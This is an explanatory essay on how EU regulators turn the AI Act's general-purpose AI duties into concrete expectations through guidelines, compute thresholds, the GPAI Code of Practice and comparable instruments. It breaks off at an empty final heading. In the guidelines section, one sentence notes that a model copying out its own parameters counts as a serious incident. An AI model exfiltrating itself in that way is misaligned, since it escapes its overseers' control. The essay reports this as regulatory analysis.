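# How regulators turn vague duties into concrete expectations for general-purpose AI: guidelines, codes of practice, specification decisions and no-action letters

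## Vague duties in AI law and the instruments that fill them in

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, one of its chapters has applied to companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Many of the chapter's duties are short and broad, such as duties to "assess and mitigate" certain risks or keep an "adequate" level of security. Most of the detail comes from later documents.

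Regulators can supply that detail by publishing guidelines, having experts write a code of practice, asking a standards body for a technical standard, or telling one company exactly what it must do. The problem is older than AI. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on very large platform companies, the European Commission holds public workshops on compliance and issues binding "specification decisions". US financial regulators have for decades answered companies' questions with no-action letters, in which the regulator or its staff commit not to pursue a named party for conduct that party has described. In all these settings, the companies bound by the duty usually know most about what compliance would involve. Drawing on their knowledge can make the duty clearer and firmer, but it can also let them decide how much the duty requires of them.

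### One duty, read closely

The European Commission's overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, divides the duties into two tiers. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this second tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

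Article 55 contains most of the extra duties. Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

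Suppose a compliance officer has only this text to guide her and a model due for release in two months. She knows that testing is compulsory and must be documented. She does not know which protocols count as standardised, because when the duty took effect there was no European standard for GPAI models and the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for one. "State of the art" helps little, because testing methods change within months and two competent teams could disagree about whether a week of adversarial testing is plenty or far too little. She also cannot tell whether her own colleagues may do the testing or outsiders have to.

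Systemic risks are even harder to identify. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help with building a biological weapon plainly fits this definition. Bias in the hiring tools that other firms build on the model, or a slow decline in the quality of news, also fits on a broad reading. A company that takes the broad reading needs different staff and a much larger budget. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no level of risk at which they may stop working, or above which they must withhold the model.

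Lawyers could reasonably disagree even about when the duty to assess begins, and so about whether the officer should have started her assessment a year ago, during training. The duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, but the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

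### Rules, standards and what each one costs

Legal theorists would call the 10^25 threshold a rule and the duty to mitigate systemic risks a standard. A rule fixes what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard states a goal whose meaning a regulator or court settles case by case. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats this difference in timing as separate from how detailed a law is, so a rule can be a single crude number or run to a hundred pages.

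Kaplow treated the choice between them largely as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, since somebody has to work out the right conduct in advance. Standards tend to cost more each time they come into play, both for people deciding how to act and for the official or judge who later has to assess what they did. How often the conduct occurs therefore matters a great deal. Write R and S for the cost of creating a rule and a standard, r and s for the cost of applying each of them once, and n for the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

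R + n·r < S + n·s, which is the same as n > (R − S) / (s − r).

In an invented example, a rule costs €10 million to write and a standard €1 million, while each application costs €5,000 under the rule and €50,000 under the standard. The rule becomes less expensive overall after 200 applications (€9 million divided by €45,000). Road traffic law reaches that number within minutes, but the law on advanced AI may never reach it. If ten providers each release four models a year, the law applies 40 times a year, and if testing methods change so fast that a rule lasts only two years, officials will have to replace it after 80 uses. Over those two years the rule costs €10.4 million and the standard €5 million, so on these numbers the legislators did well to leave the duty open.

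The result reverses when the stakes are large. A provider and its regulator will spend far more than €50,000 on working out what a standard requires of a model that might help someone make a weapon. At €500,000 per application, the break-even point falls to about 18 applications, and the two-year cost of the standard rises to €41 million, four times that of the rule. Kaplow's other main argument also favours rules. When people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. This matters especially when a mistake is hard to reverse. If a company has already let the public download a model, it cannot recall the copies once its tests are found to be inadequate.

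Fast change favours a standard over a rule that is not updated, because an outdated rule leads people to do the wrong thing with confidence. This example uses the original application costs and adds the harm from mistakes, again with invented figures. Misjudgements under the standard cost an average of €1 million per release. A rule reduces that to €200,000 in its first year, but causes €2 million of harm per release in its second, when it still fits the previous year's models. The two-year totals are now €85 million for the standard and €98.4 million for the rule. If officials rewrite the rule every year, at full price, the total is €36.4 million.

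In this last version, the cost of drafting hardly matters compared with whether the text is right and how quickly someone can correct it. A legislature is too slow to make such corrections. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Guidelines and codes are appealing because they can be as detailed as a rule, and officials can revise them without a new law.

Kaplow's comparison treats the costs as public knowledge, which is an important omission for AI. A provider knows what another month of testing would cost and what its earlier tests found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, learns most of this from the provider. Under an open standard, the company can use what it knows to choose the reading of the duty that costs it least, then argue that nothing better was feasible. A precise rule makes this much harder, but the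 people who write the rule need the same information and have to get it from the same companies.

### Why the legislators left the duties open

The EU wrote its duties for GPAI models in haste, which helps explain why they are vague. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no separate duties for these models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when negotiations were well under way, and the EU's two legislative bodies reacted differently. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems through a later Commission act. The European Parliament preferred general principles together with more concrete requirements for what it called foundation models. Neither proposed a code of practice. That idea apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed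 "un-tested norms" for such models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Codes of practice entered the text during the closed final negotiations, which left no public record. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise describes the GPAI rules as a late addition, for which a voluntary code offers the detailed guidance.

There were also good reasons for caution. Gardhouse and her co-authors study AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals over time with little human oversight. They argue that agents undermine tacit assumptions behind the Act, for instance that a model's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. If legislators had written a detailed test protocol into Article 55 in 2023, they would probably have written it for chatbots. They also lacked much of the knowledge that a good protocol requires, because the leading developers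 were the ones who had built the models, run the tests and seen the failures.

Some of the vagueness was surely prudent. The known history also fits a less flattering account, in which governments that disagreed about how strictly to treat these models settled on duties without fixing how strict they would be. Without a record of the final talks, there is no way to tell how much each motive mattered. Either way, the effect for companies was that the argument about strictness moved from the legislature to the people who drafted the later documents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for providers, together with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

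Delays in supplying the detail have already caused problems in another part of the AI Act. The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the administration of justice, depend on technical standards that were not ready in time. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the late standards and delays in setting up national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

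### How a provider shows that it complies

Some duties in the GPAI chapter are more specific than the duty on systemic risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* sets out the duties of all providers, and its annexes list the minimum content of the technical documentation and of the information that a provider must give to firms building on its model. The copyright policy must cover ways of finding and respecting rightsholders' refusals to have their works mined for data, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", a phrase about as vague as its counterpart in Article 55. The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed". That would be a pure standard on its own, but the provider must follow a template from the AI Office, so officials decide the level of detail in advance for all providers. Providers of free and open-source models need not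 supply the two kinds of documentation unless their models carry systemic risk.

Articles 53 and 55 offer the same ways of proving compliance. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means it is assumed to have met its duty, as far as the standard covers that duty, unless a regulator rebuts the assumption. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance". This is weaker than a presumption, because adherence to a code counts only as evidence and the Commission can still conclude, on the facts of the case, that the provider fell short. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

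Suppose three providers have run identical tests on similar models, and a harmonised standard now prescribes exactly those tests. The provider that followed the standard can wait for the AI Office to prove the tests insufficient. One that relied on a code before the standard appeared could point to the matching commitment and would probably face few questions, though it had no guarantee. A provider that designed the tests itself has to explain from the beginning why they are good enough. All three have the same legal duty, but they differ in who has to do the persuading, and that can decide the outcome when the duty is this vague.

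*Article 56* sets out the procedure for codes, whose drafting the AI Office encourages and facilitates. The Office may invite all GPAI providers to help draft a code, while civil society organisations, academics and other interested groups "may support the process", so companies had a more favoured role than other groups from the start. A code should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators "as appropriate". The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may impose its own common rules. The only code so far under this article is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

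Until the amendment of July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. It was unclear what that would mean. On one reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council removed the power and left a single assessment, in which the Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, the body that represents the member states. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although no separate approval procedure remains. The sensible reading is that a favourable assessment now counts as approval. The Commission has supported this reading in writing about another code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, where it said that without an assessment, adherence would lack the same "legal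 and supervisory value".

The table lists these texts alongside the instruments from the DMA and US finance. A gatekeeper is a large platform company that the Commission has designated under the DMA.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Whom it binds | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | All companies under the law in question | No company and no court; in practice the Commission is expected to keep to them | Rarely on their own; a court can depart from them when it reviews a decision |
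| Code of practice | For the GPAI Code, independent experts whom the AI Office appointed, with input from providers and others | GPAI providers | Nobody directly; the Commission holds signatories to their commitments | Unsettled; most likely through a dispute over a decision against a provider |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Any provider that chooses to use it | Nobody, but a regulator has to rebut the presumption of conformity | Yes, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal |
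| Compliance workshop (DMA) | Nobody writes a legal text; the gatekeeper presents its measures and others question them | The gatekeeper and the businesses and users affected | Nobody | No, since there is no legal act to review |
| Specification decision (DMA) | The Commission | One named gatekeeper | That gatekeeper | Yes, the gatekeeper can ask the EU courts to annul it |
| No-action letter (US) | A regulator or its staff | The party that asked | No court and no private plaintiff; the regulator normally keeps to it | Usually not |

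Only a specification decision is binding, and it binds one company at a time. Guidelines and codes cover a whole industry, but firms are formally free to depart from them. In practice few will want to, since they would risk a dispute with the regulator that they could lose. Non-binding texts can therefore govern most of what companies do from day to day, and judges are less likely to examine them than binding decisions. If a code requires too little, the providers that benefit have no reason to sue, and an outsider who objects may struggle to find a decision to challenge.

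## Commission guidelines: who counts as a provider, and what happens when guidance is late

The compliance officer has to know whether the duties apply to her company before she can ask how much testing is enough. Most of the answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties took effect. The guidelines explain which models count, which company is the provider, when a model reaches the market, and which open-source releases are exempt from some of the duties. They add little on what the duties require, though they do address the term "serious incident", which providers must report under Article 55. In the Commission's view, this includes a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or a model copying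 them out by itself.

### A threshold measured in training operations

The Act defines a GPAI model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard for a developer to measure. A recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general. The Commission combined model size and data into one measure, training compute, which is the number of operations that training takes. Under its "indicative criterion", a model is a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

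For most large language models, a simple formula is close enough:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours at half the peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 10^23 operations.

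*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the usual case for this measure, that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and more capable models may pose greater risks. A developer also knows the figure without testing the model. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. Of the eight models in its annex, for example, one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeded it because its developer had used far more data.

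Most developers can treat 10^23 operations as the rule, but the Act's open standard still decides unusual cases. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech, and an exceptionally versatile model below the threshold is one. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

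### Modifying another company's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

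For the model with 10 billion parameters, a third of the original compute is 4 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, here about 670 billion. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes only 0.05% of the original compute, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A modifier that does reach it has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties in Article 55.

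If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for all others. Suppose training the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations, but its developer keeps the figure secret. A modifier that knew the figure would become a provider at about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. One that cannot estimate it becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^22, a threshold fifty times lower, so the developer's customers bear the consequences of its secrecy.

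### Market release, open source and notification

The duties generally begin when a provider first makes a model available in the EU, paid or free, whether for download, through a programming interface, or inside a chatbot or app. The Commission also counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service provided to others, or if it affects people's rights. A bank that used its own unreleased model to decide on loans would therefore seem to be covered.

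A developer outside Europe may supply a model there to another firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the firm selling the product becomes the provider and must document a model it did not train.

The open-source exemption lifts the documentation duties and frees providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires firms with many users to get extra permission. The provider may sell optional support, but it may not make access depend on paid support or offer the model only on its own website alongside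 paid advertising. The guidelines are not quite consistent on safety terms. One paragraph rules out any restriction on use beyond crediting the author and sharing on similar terms, while a later one accepts proportionate bans on dangerous uses. A developer that forbids work on weapons would probably keep the exemption under the later paragraph.

The open-source exemptions do not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed the threshold. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know this before training begins, and the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the large initial training run.

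The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance by using forecasts of test scores, but it has the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. It may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so that level rises as the field progresses, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission formally changes it. More and more providers could therefore exceed the threshold yet have a decent argument that their models are not among the most advanced.

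### Cases that the arithmetic does not settle

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models have written. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider must count the compute spent on generating this synthetic data, including any samples it threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens needs 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Generating 3 trillion synthetic tokens for it with a model twice its size, at about two operations per parameter for each token, adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total of 1.08 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but if the company publishes the data, the count for the same model falls back to 8.4 × 10^24. The Commission excludes publicly accessible data because developers may be unable to tell published synthetic text from other public text.

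Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", exposes a larger gap. The student's provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, plus the compute used to generate any unpublished outputs it learned from. The student can stay well below the 10^25 threshold even if its teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and passed on much of its ability. The Commission can still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, but it has to find the model first, because the provider has no duty to notify.

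In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and its developer uses the scores to adjust it. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". They exclude the training of reward models, the separate models that do the scoring, but have no rule for generating the attempts, so it is defensible either to count that compute or to leave it out. The choice can determine whether a company is a provider. Suppose a company adapts a model with 10 billion parameters, and its threshold is 4 × 10^22 operations. Generating 2 trillion tokens of attempts takes 4 × 10^22 operations, and training on 300 billion of those tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22. The company is a provider only if the attempts count, which brings the total to 5.8 × 10^22.

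The guidelines also don't explain how to add up several small modifications. Three companies could modify the same model in turn, each adding 3 × 10^22 operations, or 25% of its original compute. Together they would have added 75%, but none would have reached the one-third threshold. A single modification can also take a model past 10^25 operations without requiring anyone to notify under the indicative tests. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the original developer stayed below that level and the modifier added only 22%. The Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly.

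A provider's compute estimate need only be accurate to within 30% in its own best judgement, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Outsiders cannot easily check these estimates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify the compute figures providers declare.

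### What changed after the consultation

The AI Office sought comments on a draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The table compares its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) with the final text.

| Point | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a GPAI model | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Threshold for modifying an ordinary GPAI model | About 3 × 10^21, whatever the model's size | A third of the original model's compute |
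| Threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 | A third of the original model's compute |
| Modification that takes the total past 10^25 | The modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties if it could know the original figure | No such rule |
| Further training by the original developer | A new model if the training is large enough | Always the same model |
| Estimates of compute | Approximations valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% |
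| Paid support for an open-source model | Ends the exemption, except between very small firms | Allowed if optional |

All these changes ease the burden on companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the modifier threshold as unchanged, but it rose twelvefold for the model with 10 billion parameters. The consultation also tightened the guidelines in places. The final text covers models that generate only speech and includes the rule on essential internal use.

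The Commission said it raised the main threshold tenfold because several of the small models behind the original figure came from academics and non-profit researchers, who did not represent the developers the Act was meant for. It gave no reason for dropping the rule on totals above 10^25. Besides the public comments, it drew on a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre and showed an earlier version to the member states, so the direction of the changes does not prove that companies brought them about.

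The new treatment of a developer's own further training could have large effects. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this later date to those models throughout their lifecycle. A literal reading would let a developer keep training an old model, release much stronger versions in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

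The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and experience require, but it appears not to have revised them so far. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July 2026, still gives 10^23 as the threshold.

### Non-binding guidelines with practical force

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the GPAI duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even if a company that interprets the Act differently is right, it may need years of litigation to prove it.

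In places the Commission goes beyond interpretation. It writes that providers that do not follow the Code "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office, and suggests that they compare these with the Code's. Orrick points out that the Commission names no legal basis for expecting this information without first requesting it. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* nevertheless lists the reports among the documents providers should submit. A company could decline, but the Commission warns in the guidelines that those outside the Code may face more requests for information and model access.

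Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) found the guidelines helpful but saw "gaps and important questions". One is the officer's doubt about when her assessment should have begun. The Commission now dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large initial training run and expects risk assessment throughout that lifecycle. But Orrick notes that the guidelines hardly clarify how the duties apply before a model is on the market, which the AI Office had promised to do.

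### Late guidance on high-risk systems

GPAI providers had two weeks to read their guidelines, but companies with high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, did not get theirs on time. Article 6 of the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a daily briefing on EU digital law, reported the next day that none had appeared. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still listed them as a draft.

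Companies needed the examples. Mayer Brown reports that under the draft, a tool that only turns qualifications chosen by a person into a job description would be exempt, but a tool that chooses the qualifications itself would be high-risk. A small software firm could hardly have been confident of that from the Act alone.

The technical standards came even later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. By then, the Commission had not yet requested standards for GPAI models.

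The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, as part of a package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It wanted the start of the duties to depend on the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and Council kept those dates but removed the condition, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for uses such as recruitment and education now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028, two years after the general start date of August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

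### Should the law wait for its guidance?

The Commission missed its own deadline for guidelines, which was awkward because it had already proposed postponing the duties over other missing guidance. If late guidance postpones the duties, anyone who benefits from the delay has a reason to be slow. Companies help write the standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues already regard that influence as a risk. The official accounts contain no sign that anybody stalled on purpose, and standards for such a new field are hard to write, but the incentive exists either way. The legislators replaced the condition with fixed dates, so at least a further delay in the standards would not automatically postpone the duties.

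The reply that nobody can comply with an undefined duty is persuasive where a company cannot tell whether the law covers it, as with the recruitment tools. It is weaker for the duties themselves. The Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems over several articles, and following a standard is voluntary, so a company could have started on risk management and documentation without one. It would have risked doing the work twice, which is a greater burden for a small firm than a large one.

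The GPAI duties began on time in August 2025 without a single harmonised standard, but the legislators had delayed the Commission's enforcement powers by a year. During that year, the Commission invited providers that expected difficulties to tell it how and when they would comply. A similar arrangement for high-risk systems would have kept companies working on compliance while sparing them fines for honest misreadings. It would have been harder to run, because the AI Office deals with a limited number of model developers, many of them large, whereas high-risk systems come from many more firms. Some of the national authorities meant to supervise those systems were also not ready. These difficulties justify some leniency, but hardly a complete suspension of the duties.

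The postponement also reopened the law to other changes. According to Mayer Brown, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer AI functions in products will count as high-risk, and extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. But they also banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. People assessed by high-risk systems, such as job applicants and students, have the most to lose from the delay, because they must wait until December 2027 for the protections. If most of the standards are still missing then, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement.

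## How the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was written, approved and signed

GPAI providers had no harmonised standard to follow when their duties began on 2 August 2025, but they had the Code. The Commission had published it 23 days earlier, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all providers under Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers the extra duties under Article 55. The Code contains 40 measures in total, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

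Outside experts wrote the Code, with advice from the companies that would later sign it. The Commission then assessed it, but has since said that it could only accept or reject the text as a whole. A compliance officer who relies on one particular measure therefore has reason to ask whether the Commission endorsed that measure individually.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 by inviting organisations and experts to take part. According to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in March 2025, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online kick-off meeting on 30 September. They included model providers, firms that build on the models, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. Marcelin and Apraxine cite a higher Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the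 first drafting round. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and public bodies from other parts of the world attended as observers.

The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should manage them internally. The Office also selected thirteen independent experts from among the applicants to serve as chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

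| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off meeting |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop between the chairs and model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for a finished code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 17 July 2025 | The AI Office invites providers to sign |
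| 1 August 2025 | Adequacy assessment and first list of signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin |

After each draft, participants could speak at a meeting of their working group or send written comments within two weeks. The AI Office also ran an online survey on the second draft. Most of the detail must have come in writing, since giving 1,000 people two minutes each to speak would have taken 33 hours. Providers could also meet the chairs in separate workshops, and the AI Office had scheduled four rounds of these by the end of March 2025. The Commission justified the extra meetings by noting that the Code was addressed mainly to providers.

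Participants had no vote. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text and decided which comments to accept. Formally, the AI Office only coordinated the discussions, documented the outcomes and made sure everyone had the same information. But it had also chosen the drafters and set the timetable, and the drafters knew their work would be of little use if the Commission found it inadequate.

It is harder to tell who settled the final wording. The gaps between versions grew from five weeks to twelve and then to seventeen, and the third gap ended with the finished Code, so the wider group of participants had no formal round of comments on the text that companies would sign. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports a complaint from several members of the European Parliament that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals, and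 that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. If they were right about the removals, the independent experts did not fully control their own text. The Commission had also hired consultancies to support the drafting, and Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaign groups accused them of conflicts of interest.

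The AI Office itself drafted a closely related document, the template for the public summary of training content, instead of leaving the drafting to others as it had with the Code. It drew on more than 430 responses to a public consultation and then let participants in the Code comment on its preliminary ideas until 31 January 2025. Much the same people gave advice on both texts, but officials were openly responsible for the template.

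Missing the 2 May deadline had no direct legal consequence, because the Commission could impose its own rules only if no code was ready by 2 August, but the delay left companies little time. Several industries were already calling for a pause in the AI Act, and Marcelin and Apraxine report that the Commission refused to move any legal deadline. But it was willing to discuss when companies would have to implement the Code, and suggested the end of 2025.

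Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended the finished text to providers, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (quoted in Andrews). The industry association CCIA Europe still found it too prescriptive. Civil society groups had complained throughout the drafting that the experts deferred too much to technology companies.

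### A finding of adequacy and an unused power

The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect. They found it adequate, so providers could rely on it to demonstrate compliance.

A negative assessment would have left providers without a code when their obligations began the next day, and the Commission would have had to write common rules quickly or judge every company's methods from scratch. This pressure gave officials a strong reason to accept a text that was good overall, even if they had doubts about some of its provisions, but there is no evidence that it changed the outcome.

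The Commission could have gone further and given the Code "general validity" through an implementing act. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of experts from the member states could have blocked the Commission's draft by a qualified majority. Under EU voting rules, a qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population.

On a strict reading, general validity would have extended the Code to non-signatories, so Meta would have had to follow it even without signing. A milder reading is that it would only have confirmed the Code's standing in every member state. The Commission had not used its power to grant general validity by February 2026, and the legislators abolished that power five months later, so the question will not be settled. The Code remains voluntary, and the finding of adequacy is its only official approval.

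### What a signature changes

To sign, a company emails a form to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) specifies that the person signing must have the authority to bind the company, as a senior executive would. The invitation went out on 17 July 2025, so a company that wanted to be on the first public list had about two weeks to decide. The guidelines on who counts as a provider appeared a day after the invitation. The adequacy assessment came out only on the day of the list, so the earliest signatories committed before the Code had officially been found adequate.

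In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory adheres to the Code. This makes supervision more predictable. For example, an official reviewing a signatory's model evaluations can start from the commitments in the safety and security chapter without first establishing what "state of the art" means. The Commission also said in its published questions and answers on the Code that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

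Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Even if a signatory carries out every measure in the safety and security chapter, the AI Office can still find that it breached Article 55, for instance by overlooking an obvious systemic risk.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not automatically illegal. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act or obstructing its supervision, and missing a deadline in the Code might do neither. A signatory that missed one would have to show that it had met the underlying duty in some other way, as non-signatories must from the start.

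A company that has a systemic-risk model but hasn't signed the Code needs a complete file of its own to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The file includes technical documentation, a copyright policy, model evaluations, risk mitigation, an incident procedure and a description of the company's security. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing these measures with the Code's, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain its compliance by reference to it.

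Signing the code is usually cheaper for a small developer, because the code already sets out how to comply. A very large developer can afford lawyers and may prefer to stay free to argue for a less demanding reading of the Act, especially if it expects to win on a point that matters to its business.

### Who signed and who refused

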